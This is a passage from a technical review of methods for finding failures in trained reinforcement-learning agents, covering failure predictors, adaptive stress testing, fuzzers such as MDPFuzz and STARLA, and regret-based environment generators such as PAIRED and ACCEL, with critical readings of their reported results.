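Replaying old failures found more failures than the original procedure in two of these tasks, 31 in parking and 13 in driving. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, alters old failures to raise the predicted risk of failure. Its most productive version found 27 failures in parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 in driving. The agents learned to solve the failing cases when training resumed on them, so the cases were fair tests.

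The most direct check on the assumption comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*. They reran thousands of logged starts with the final agent and compared the results with the log. Only 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed, which sounds reassuring, but most of the outcomes were passes that stayed passes. The failures look much less stable. These percentages follow approximately from Xu and colleagues' counts:

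| | Logged failures that fail again | Logged passes that now fail | Share of the final agent's failures that the log recorded as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

A failure in the log makes the final agent about ten times as likely to fail from the same start in two of the tasks, and almost 90 times as likely in parking. The log is therefore a useful guide, but roughly a third to a half of the final agent's failures happened at starts where an earlier agent had passed. Some of these changes are luck because each start was rerun only once, so the true overlap is probably higher than the table shows.

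Xu and colleagues also compared methods on 50 runs each, counting only failures that were not already in the log. Ranking random starts with a simple predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did, found 2.0 failures in parking and 11.6 for the humanoid. Random testing found 0.5 in parking, as did the fuzzer MDPFuzz, and at most 4 for the humanoid. These gains of about three or four times are much smaller than a 3,100-fold one, but the humanoid here failed on about 7% of starts, so even a perfect predictor could improve on random sampling only about 15-fold. The driving comparison is harder to trust because the random tracks were probably easier than the logged ones. Random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 runs, although the agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks.

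Some of the 42 driving failures credited to Indago may be rediscoveries of logged ones. When Xu and colleagues used the same kind of evolutionary search in driving with their own predictor, 33 of the 37 failures it found were exact copies of logged failures.

A simple predictor uses only the start and the outcome of each episode, while DreamTest's own predictor learns from every recorded step how the environment changes and how the agent acts. It then simulates several episodes from a new start and averages their predicted chance of failure. Ranking starts by the combined predictions of ten such models found 6.6 new failures in parking and 21.5 for the humanoid. The simulated agent is still a copy learned from the training log, so it misses behaviour that the log doesn't contain.

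All these predictors do worst on behaviour that appears only late in training. One example is the mouse that learns to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. Early in training it wanders, and its failures depend mostly on how long and twisty the maze is. It runs confidently to an empty corner only once it can navigate well. A predictor trained on the early failures will send the tester to twisty mazes, when the maze that exposes the fault may be a simple one with the cheese moved. If the log already contains many mazes like that, the higher score for unfamiliar starts doesn't help. To check for this problem, a tester can train the predictor on the first part of the log and measure how well it ranks failures in the last part, but this won't reveal a behaviour that first appears in the final version.

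### Weakening the final policy instead

One way to avoid this problem is to train the predictor on the current policy's own failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) run a robot policy, train a predictor on its failures, use the predictor to choose harder terrain or pushes, and retrain it after each policy update. The labels are never badly out of date, but the policy has to fail often enough to supply them. When failures are rare, near misses can help. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents in easier conditions, which left only 17 usable failures in the parking log and 13 in the driving log. They then trained Indago to predict how close each episode came to failing, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Indago found 3 failures in parking,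 12 in humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 2 from replaying old failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deliberately make a weaker relative of a finished language model by adjusting a copy's weights until a chosen rare event becomes common in its output. They then sample from the copy and use importance weights to estimate how often the original would produce the event. Since the copy starts from the finished model, it should keep abilities that earlier versions lacked. In their simplest tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed over 800 times less computation than random sampling, including the computation used to make the copy. The tests used small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and events that a program can check, such as whether certain tokens appear. The tester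 must name the event in advance and supply a smooth score that guides the copy towards it, so the method measures how often a known behaviour occurs and won't find one that nobody has thought of.

### Adaptive stress testing

The predictors above choose a start and then leave the run alone. Adaptive stress testing also chooses what happens during the run, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users, and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

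maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the s's are the states of the simulation, the a's are the tester's disturbances and E is the set of failure states. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the probability of the whole sequence, so a tester can give a second agent a reward for each step equal to the logarithm of its probability and train it by reinforcement learning to reach a failure. The method needs no access to the inside of the system under test. It does need a realistic probability for each disturbance, because a search that thinks violent gusts are common will report them as likely causes of a crash.

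*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures, with less effort, than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible disturbances. However, the most likely failure is often one that no driver could have avoided, and the search keeps finding the same type of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of useful failures. Lee's differential version offers another way to screen out unavoidable failures, by looking for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

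The probability of the most likely path to failure is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. If the likeliest crash has a probability of one in a million, there could still be 10,000 other sequences, each half as likely, that together cause a crash about once in 200 runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) combines finding likely failures with estimating their rate. It draws disturbances from a proposal distribution that depends on the current state, then weights the results to estimate the rate. Each run's weight is a product of one factor per step, so small errors in the proposal multiply. If the proposal makes each disturbance 10% less likely than it should be, a run of 100 steps gets a weight of about 38,000, and one such failure can dominate the estimate.

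## Mutating test cases: fuzzing and evolutionary search

A fuzzer starts from ordinary test cases, changes them slightly at random, runs the target policy on the results and keeps the promising ones to change again. It doesn't need a log of earlier failures, as failure predictors do, or a realistic probability for every disturbance, as adaptive stress testing does. Most fuzzers run the policy on every mutant, so their scores are real results rather than predictions, but each score requires running an episode. Biagiola and Tonella's Indago instead uses a failure predictor to choose which mutants to run.

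### One round of MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states, which fuzzing researchers call seeds. To fill the pool, it draws starting states at random and runs the policy twice for each one, once from the state itself and once from a slightly altered copy. The difference in total reward R is the seed's sensitivity:

sensitivity(s) = |R(s) − R(s + Δs)|.

The tool then repeats five steps until time runs out:

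1. Choose a seed at random, with probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three seeds have sensitivities of 1, 4 and 15, MDPFuzz picks them 5%, 20% and 75% of the time.
2. Mutate the seed by making a small random change to the starting state.
3. Run the policy from the mutated state, recording the reward and every state along the way.
4. If the run ends in a crash, meaning any state that the tester has defined as a failure, save the starting state as a finding.
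5. Otherwise, add the mutated state to the pool if it earned less reward than its parent or if the run looks new. If neither is true, drop it.

A small change to a high-sensitivity seed makes a large difference, so mutating it should give varied results. Keeping the mutants with lower reward moves the pool towards failures, as long as the reward falls gradually as a failure gets closer. For example, a starting state from which a car only just avoids a collision is a better seed for further mutation than one the car handles easily.

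### Measuring whether a run is new

To decide whether a run looks new, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs have covered its sequence of states. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_(M−1), the density is

d = p(s₀) · ∏ p(s_t, s_(t+1)) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M − 2.

Each fraction estimates how often one state leads to the next. Multiplying them is valid if the next state depends only on the present one, which holds in the decision problems that MDPFuzz targets. The tool estimates p with two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each model describes a set of points as a sum of K bell-shaped clouds. If d is below a threshold τ, the run counts as new and MDPFuzz updates both models, which makes similar runs less likely to count as new later.

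A fixed threshold is a crude way to use this number. Densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. Leaving aside the first factor, a 300-step run has a density of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ if every fraction is 0.9, and about 3 × 10¹² if every fraction is 1.1. With τ at 0.01, the result may depend as much on the length of the run and the units of the state variables as on novelty. The original code avoided huge values by capping each fraction at 1, but this means extra steps can only lower the density, so longer runs tend to look more novel.

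### What the replication found

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang and colleagues report 598 crash-triggering runs across five models after 12 hours of fuzzing, and more crashes with the density model than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked the second claim and found several faults in the original code:

- In a navigation task with several agents, the pool stored references to the starting states rather than copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled up with the final states of finished runs.
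- In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.
- The version without the density model existed only for BipedalWalker, where it still computed the densities and then ignored them. This slowed down the very method that the density model had to beat.

Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented the tool from its published description, added three tasks to the original four, and tried different settings for the density model. In most cases, the version without the density model found more failures. They concluded that this way of measuring coverage does not help find more faults, though their result doesn't settle whether another measure would.

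The density model is also slow. For the simulated humanoid, Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse one test case. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the density model off for that task. In CartPole, their timings work out to about 0.2 seconds per test with MDPFuzz and 0.03 seconds with random testing.

### Recombining whole episodes

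MDPFuzz changes only the starting state. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search over whole episodes instead. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. It prefers episodes with three properties:

- a low total reward;
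- a high probability of failure, as predicted by a classifier from the groups of states that the episode visits;
- low certainty, meaning a small average gap between the probability of the policy's chosen action and that of its second choice.

STARLA combines two episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, without running the simulator. It joins them at states where the policy's estimates of future reward for each action fall into the same bands. STARLA also mutates episodes by altering one state partway through, for example by tilting the pole slightly in CartPole, and running the simulator from there. After at most ten generations, it runs the joined episodes to check that they can happen.

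This check is lenient. If the policy picks a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA gives it the recorded state in place of the real one, and discards the episode only if the policy still picks a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the two states are very similar. In CartPole, 94% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But that threshold allows an angle of up to 41° between the two state vectors, which could be a large difference. Some of the failures STARLA finds may therefore depend on the policy receiving inaccurate sensor readings.

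STARLA found 2,367 failures in CartPole and 466 in MountainCar, while random testing with the same number of executed episodes found 1,789 and 390. These gains of 32% and 19% shrink to 25% and 11% if the count includes the random episodes that STARLA starts from. The agents were also weak. The CartPole agent failed in about a third of random episodes, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding rare failures.

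### Starting the policy next to danger

A tester can also find dangerous situations without running the target policy. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano et al., 2022) does this in Super Mario Bros. A depth-first search tries actions until it finds a way through the level, going back a step whenever Mario dies or every continuation has failed. Boundary states are the points on the successful route where the search had to abandon a side branch. Mario can still survive from these states, but at least one action may lead to a position where death is unavoidable.

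Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then gives the policy control for 40 steps. The policy fails the test if Mario dies. The safest agent, which had only two moves, failed about 10% of these tests, and the least safe, which had the most moves, failed about 38%. Handing over control a few steps earlier or later revealed failures at boundary states where the basic tests had found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

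Tappler and colleagues used evolutionary search to move away from this one route. Over 50 generations, they inserted, removed and changed actions in the recorded sequence, favouring sequences that reached new states and still earned a high reward. They then started each policy from points along these sequences and compared the reward it earned from there with the reward from the rest of the sequence. When the policies took over early in a sequence, only the two-move agent did better than the recorded actions.

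These tests can reach situations deep inside a level that a search over starting states might never produce. The recorded route also shows a way out of each boundary state, so most of the tests should be fair. The tests don't depend on the policy, so different agents can take the same ones, but the search can't adapt to one policy's peculiarities. A test may also put the policy in a state it would never have reached by itself.

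### Five fuzzers and random testing

Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each in MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and repeated every search five times. They used an updated MDPFuzz that takes account of the replication, probably without the density model. The other four fuzzers put more effort into novelty. One is quality-diversity search, and the rest work as follows:

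- CureFuzz uses two neural networks, one of which learns to predict the other's output. A large prediction error marks a situation as unfamiliar.
- SeqDivFuzz compares each run with earlier ones while it is still in progress, and stops it early if it looks too similar.
- Generative testing trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on normal test cases. It then adjusts the model to produce cases that end in new final states.

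The table gives the average number of crashes and, in brackets, crashes as a share of all tests run.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Quality-diversity | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Generative testing | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
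| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, which Kang and colleagues attribute largely to its speed. Speed helps explain its lead over the slower fuzzers. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran about 359,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,400. But random testing ran 445,000, so speed can't explain why MDPFuzz beat it. MDPFuzz's guidance helped it find 84% more crashes per test than random testing, which more than made up for running 19% fewer tests. In MountainCar, the two effects almost cancelled out, and MDPFuzz found only 2% more crashes than random testing.

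Quality-diversity search had the highest crash rate per test in BipedalWalker, about three times that of random testing. It still found fewer crashes than random testing in 12 hours because it ran less than a third as many tests. This ranking depends on simulator speed. If every run took one second longer and the crash rates per test stayed the same, 12 hours would yield about 710 crashes from random testing, 1,280 from MDPFuzz and 1,810 from quality-diversity search. For a tester with a slow simulator, crashes per test are therefore a better guide than the 12-hour totals.

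CARLA is such a simulator, at about 18 seconds per test, but its results are too noisy to show which guidance is best. Across the five repeats, the standard deviation of the crash count was 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for quality-diversity search. Quality-diversity search came second, which Kang and colleagues cite as a sign that guidance matters more in complex environments. But its lead of 38 crashes over random testing is smaller than the standard error of its average, about 59. Generative testing's lead of 31 crashes is better supported, because its results varied much less.

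CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively, and in the two simpler environments they ran out long before the 12 hours were up. In BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found 1,000 crashes in every repeat. It seems to be limited to one crash per seed, in which case the count is a poor measure of how many crashes it could have found.

### Thousands of crashes, a handful of behaviours

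Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs. In a continuous environment, almost any two crashes meet that condition. To see how many kinds of crash there were, they also grouped the crashing runs by similarity. In BipedalWalker, for example, one group contained forward falls from an unsteady slow walk, and another contained backward falls after a failed recovery. The average number of groups was small:

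| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Generative testing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing (11,945 against 8,026), but they formed fewer groups. In CARLA it found almost twice as many crashes but only a third as many groups. Diverse test cases didn't guarantee diverse behaviour either. SeqDivFuzz's crashes in BipedalWalker came from about eight groups of starting conditions, the most of any method, but formed only two groups of behaviour. A result of two groups may mean there was only one kind of crash, because the score used to select the number of groups needs at least two.

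Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers because the starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two searches in a 15-dimensional space will rarely generate exactly the same starting state, even if they find the same fault. Two random searches would probably overlap just as little. Counting the groups of behaviour that the methods share would be a better test.

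In another experiment, classifiers trained to recognise one method's crashes were 93% to 100% accurate on another's. This does not necessarily mean the methods find similar crashes, because the classifiers were given only the last 25 steps before each crash, and a robot that is already toppling looks much the same whatever made it topple.

The researchers also retrained the walker on each method's crashes and ran all the fuzzers again. After training on crashes from quality-diversity search, that search found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. A drop in the crashes one fuzzer finds after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the policy has become safer. SeqDivFuzz supplied only 85 crashes, yet training on them reduced every method's later count by between 2% and 80%, so the number of crashes a fuzzer finds seems to be a poor guide to how useful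 they are for retraining.

### Finding the first failure of a reliable agent

Kang and colleagues' agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. Lin and colleagues chose much more reliable agents, which failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and measured how many tests each method needed to find the first failure.

Their own method, PRT, relies on a person to guess, before testing, which values of each parameter should make the task hardest. In CartPole, Lunar Lander and the humanoid task, these are the ends of each range, such as the largest tilt of the pole. In MountainCar, they are in the middle, where the car starts near the bottom of the valley with no speed. PRT then spreads tests evenly over the test space, beginning with the guessed values.

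With a single parameter, PRT places each new test roughly as far as possible from the existing ones. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and there are tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The end of the range, 1, is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, while the middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours, so PRT tests 1 first and then 0.5. PRT tests the ends of a range early by default, but for MountainCar the researchers fold the range so that it tests the middle early instead. With several parameters, PRT sets them one at a time, starting with whichever has the widest gap. It doesn't use the policy's results, so a tester could write out the whole list of tests in advance.

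The table shows the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repeats.

| | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Generative testing | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

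MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing in CartPole, but less than a twentieth as many in MountainCar. The reward explains much of the difference. Every successful CartPole run earns the same total, so most seeds have a sensitivity of zero and a mutation can lower the reward only by causing a failure. The fuzzer then spends its tests on small variations of cases that already pass. In MountainCar, low-reward successes surround the failures, so moving towards lower rewards leads to a failure. In Lunar Lander, some successful landings in the middle of the test space also earn low rewards, which misleads the search.

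Generative testing did far worse than random testing in MountainCar. It found a failure in only one of 20 repeats, although the agent failed about once in 1,800 random tests. Lin and colleagues had trouble training its model, and it generated many cases at the edges of the test space, while the failures were near the centre.

The humanoid results don't clearly separate the methods. Even for random testing, an average over 20 repeats typically varies by about 22% by chance. At the agent's measured failure rate, random testing should take about 890 tests on average to find the first failure, so the 1,261 in the table was probably high by chance. PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search on the humanoid was also not statistically significant.

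MDPFuzz's win in MountainCar also looks less impressive once preparation is included. Lin and colleagues started MDPFuzz and CureFuzz with 2,000 random test cases that the policy had passed, and appear not to have counted these cases. Adding them brings MDPFuzz's total to about 2,100, roughly the same as random testing. At the MountainCar agent's failure rate, a tester running 2,000 random cases to build the starting set would have about a 67% chance of finding a failure before fuzzing began. In CartPole the chance would be about 99%.

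### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies measure different things. Once a fuzzer has found a region where the policy fails, small changes to the starting state often produce more failures. Kang and colleagues count each of those as another crash, so a search that stays in the region gets a higher total. Lin and colleagues stop counting at the first failure, before the fuzzer can benefit from searching nearby.

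The starting pools add to the difference. At the failure rates Kang and colleagues measured, 1,000 random seeds in BipedalWalker would include about 16 on which the policy already fails, and 100 seeds in CARLA would include about seven. Fuzzers that start close to known failures don't have to find a failing region first. Lin and colleagues used only seeds that the agents passed, and those agents rarely failed. The studies also seem to have used different versions of MDPFuzz, since Lin and colleagues kept the density model except in the humanoid task. Kang and colleagues didn't include CartPole, where the reward gives a fuzzer almost no guidance.

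These results suggest using random or evenly spread tests to find a first failure, then a fuzzer to see how far the failing region extends. Lin and colleagues also propose combining PRT with methods that exploit clustered failures well. The evenly spread tests should continue after the first failure, because a fuzzer can get stuck in one region. In CartPole, quality-diversity search concentrated on the failures it had found and missed others near the left end of the track. Lin and colleagues report that giving it more tests made little difference.

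### When the guess is part of the blind spot

PRT's success suggests that many of these failures were not well hidden. It needed an average of 63 tests in CartPole, where the test space has only 16 corners, and an engineer who knew the task could have tried all 16 by hand. In three of the four tasks, the fuzzers needed more tests than a method built on a simple human guess. A fuzzer should therefore be compared with an engineer who spends an hour trying the obvious hard cases, as well as with random testing.

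But testing based on a guess about difficulty finds mainly the failures that people expect. Lin and colleagues trained nine agents on CartPole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar, using eight learning algorithms. Across the algorithms, failures clustered near the places they had marked as hard, but isolated failures also occurred elsewhere. PRT can find those only by spacing its tests evenly, which can't cover much of a space with 47 parameters. Even a slightly wrong guess can greatly increase the number of tests needed. In MountainCar, the failures were centred near position −0.3 instead of the guessed −0.5, and PRT needed more than four times as many tests as MDPFuzz, not counting MDPFuzz's preparation.

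Policies can fail in places that look easy, as Gross and colleagues' CartPole agent and DeepMind's maze agents did. Suppose a tester expects trouble in 10% of the test space and puts 800 of 1,000 tests there. If the policy fails once in a thousand runs in the other 90%, the remaining 200 tests have an 82% chance of missing the failure. Ordinary random testing would put about 900 tests in that 90% and have a 41% chance of missing it.

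A policy pretrained without a task may have no hard cases to guess and no reward to lower. Novelty scores like CureFuzz's could still guide the search, though none of these experiments tried them on such a policy. In CARLA, CureFuzz found 140 crashes from about 12 groups of starting conditions, while random testing found 157 from two groups. A search like CureFuzz's may be better at exploring a policy's range of behaviours than at finding crashes, but these studies recorded only crashes.

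## Generating environments by regret

A search for low reward will choose impossible test cases if the test space contains any. Searching for high regret instead does not favour these cases, because even the best policy fails on them. Researchers developed regret-based generators mainly to train agents, an approach called unsupervised environment design. The developer leaves some settings of the environment open, such as wall positions in a maze, and a program chooses them to suit the agent's current abilities.

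### Three ways to choose a maze

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the approach and compared three generators:

- Domain randomisation draws the settings at random.
- A minimax generator learns to push the agent's reward as low as possible.
- PAIRED, their own method, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, alongside the main agent, called the protagonist. The generator learns to maximise the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's.

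Suppose a generator can build only three mazes, and each agent's reward is its chance of reaching the goal:

| | Open room | Long detour | Goal walled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Antagonist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Domain randomisation uses each maze a third of the time. The minimax generator always walls in the goal, because that gives the protagonist the lowest possible return, 0, but the protagonist learns nothing from that maze. PAIRED builds the long detour. As the protagonist gets better at detours, the gap between its return and the antagonist's closes, and the generator has to find a different kind of maze. But PAIRED also ignores any maze that defeats both agents, even if a better policy could solve it.

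The minimax problem appeared in practice when Dennis and colleagues let generators apply forces to the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. Once the minimax generator could use its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. In the two hardest hand-designed mazes, which none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes in none.

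PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. This gives the generator a clearer signal, but it exaggerates regret. If both agents solve a maze half the time and each gets four runs, the expected gap is 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the agents are equally good. A tester who uses this method should compare the two agents' averages instead.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest achievable worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where the generator and antagonist together can't widen the gap and the protagonist can't narrow it. If outcomes also divide clearly into successes and failures, and some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then the protagonist does too. However, training may never reach an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and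 colleagues, 2021) found that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing levels

A PAIRED generator places dozens of walls before it receives a single reward, so it's hard for it to learn which walls mattered. Level replay avoids this problem by generating levels at random and keeping the useful ones. The version that Jiang and colleagues recommend works as follows:

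1. With a fixed probability, draw a new random level, run the agent on it without training, and give the level a score that stands in for regret.
2. Add the level to a store of limited size if its score is high enough.
3. The rest of the time, pick a level from the store, train the agent on it and update its score.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that the choice in step 3 favours levels with high scores and levels whose scores may be out of date because the agent hasn't run them for a long time.

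Randomly drawn levels are rarely intricate. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* therefore introduces ACCEL, which also makes small edits to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding or removing a few blocks, and stores the edited copies that score highly. It can build complicated mazes starting from empty rooms. By the paper's aggregate measure, agents trained this way solved nearly all the held-out mazes, while agents trained with level replay alone solved less than 80%.

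Editing relies on similar levels having similar regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give an example where this fails in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. In most random mazes with a key and a locked door, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. If adding one block closes the last way round, the agent has to fetch the key first. The scores of the earlier mazes would not guide the search towards that block.

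Mead and colleagues return to a learned generator, but theirs builds the level while the agent explores it, so each part can have its own reward. The generator fills in only what the agent is about to see for the first time. This avoids the objection to changing a test mid-run, because nothing the agent has already seen changes.

### How the scores go wrong

Replay methods use cheaper scores in place of true regret. Most of these rely on the agent's value estimate V(s), its own prediction of the reward still to come from state s. The prediction error at step t is

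δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ discounts later rewards. A positive error means that things went better than the agent expected. The original method, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), scores a level by the average size of the agent's errors in either direction. Two later scores try to get closer to regret:

- Positive value loss adds up the discounted errors from each step to the end of the run, replaces negative totals with zero and averages the results.
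- MaxMC averages R_max − V(s_t) over the run, where R_max is the highest total reward the agent has ever earned on the level.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) proposes a simpler score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level.

Consider the best case for these scores, in which the agent's value estimate is exactly its chance of success throughout the run. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, the scores work out as follows:

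| | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 after a success | 0.09 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For positive value loss, a successful run scores 1 − p and a failed run scores 0, so the average is p(1 − p). None of the scores distinguishes a solvable level that always defeats the agent from an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to learnability. In training, the problem may be temporary, because the agent may improve enough to solve the level occasionally. For a tester, the solvable levels that always defeat the agent are the most important ones in the table.

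Real value estimates are much worse than this. If an agent always solves a level but estimates its chance of success at 20%, both positive value loss and MaxMC score the level 0.8. The level then goes near the top of the store even though it has no regret. Rutherford and colleagues found this kind of error with a simulated robot that navigates by range sensor. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that many solved levels scored highly. They suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to estimate values well.

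*TRACED* (2025) estimates regret as positive value loss plus a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change. It proves that the right weight on this term gives a tighter limit on the estimate's worst-case error, but the estimate for any particular level can still be wrong.

Mead and colleagues' own score, Maximised Negative Advantage, compares the agent's most optimistic estimate during a run with how the run went afterwards, and is high when the run fell short. It can identify a hard level from a failed run. But the score is also high when an agent wrongly expects to reach a sealed-off goal, so they set it to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This brings back the blind spot shown in the table.

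### Does the designed curriculum help?

Most comparisons of these methods use mazes and other two-dimensional environments. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tests 14 ways of choosing training terrain on five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, describe each terrain. Because ACCEL starts with easy levels, the paper includes controls that draw easier terrain at random, without selecting it by score.

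The table shows success rates on two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random test terrain is at a quarter of full difficulty, and the unseen terrain consists of stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured shapes that none of the methods used in training.

| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, unseen | Barkour, random | Barkour, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
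| Random, easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| Harder after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On random terrain, an easy start accounts for all of ACCEL's advantage over full-difficulty training. On unseen terrain, ACCEL beats easy random terrain by 6.5 points on Go1 and 10 on Barkour, but mixing difficulties gets more than half of that gain. The last row shows a standard method in legged robotics that makes the terrain harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it doesn't get far enough, without estimating regret.

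The standard robotics method was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons across five robots and four sets of test terrain. The same was true of ACCEL in 11 comparisons and PAIRED in one, although PAIRED took almost twice as long to run. The gap between 13 and 11 means little, since each result rests on five training runs and a method can be "not significantly worse than the best" just because its results vary widely. Policies for Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped, so their rankings could change with more training.

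These results show how much random tests can miss, though they don't measure how well a generator finds failures in a finished policy. On Go1, policies trained on easy random terrain and policies trained by the standard robotics method differ by less than a point when tested on random terrain, but by 7.2 points on unseen terrain.

### What changes when the policy is frozen

A frozen policy doesn't learn, so the generator doesn't need to keep levels within the policy's reach. Levels that the policy never solves should stay in the store until the tester has checked whether they can be solved. Scores also don't go out of date, so the tester can use repeat runs to measure failure rates more precisely.

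Freezing the protagonist also removes the pressure on the generator to find new kinds of level. In the three-maze example, training raises the protagonist's score on the long detour from 0.2 and eventually closes the gap. A frozen protagonist stays at 0.2, so the generator can go on producing detours indefinitely. The tester has to push the generator towards other levels, for example by penalising levels that resemble earlier findings or by restarting the search with detours excluded. MADRID, a tool for testing frozen policies, combines regret with quality-diversity search for this purpose.

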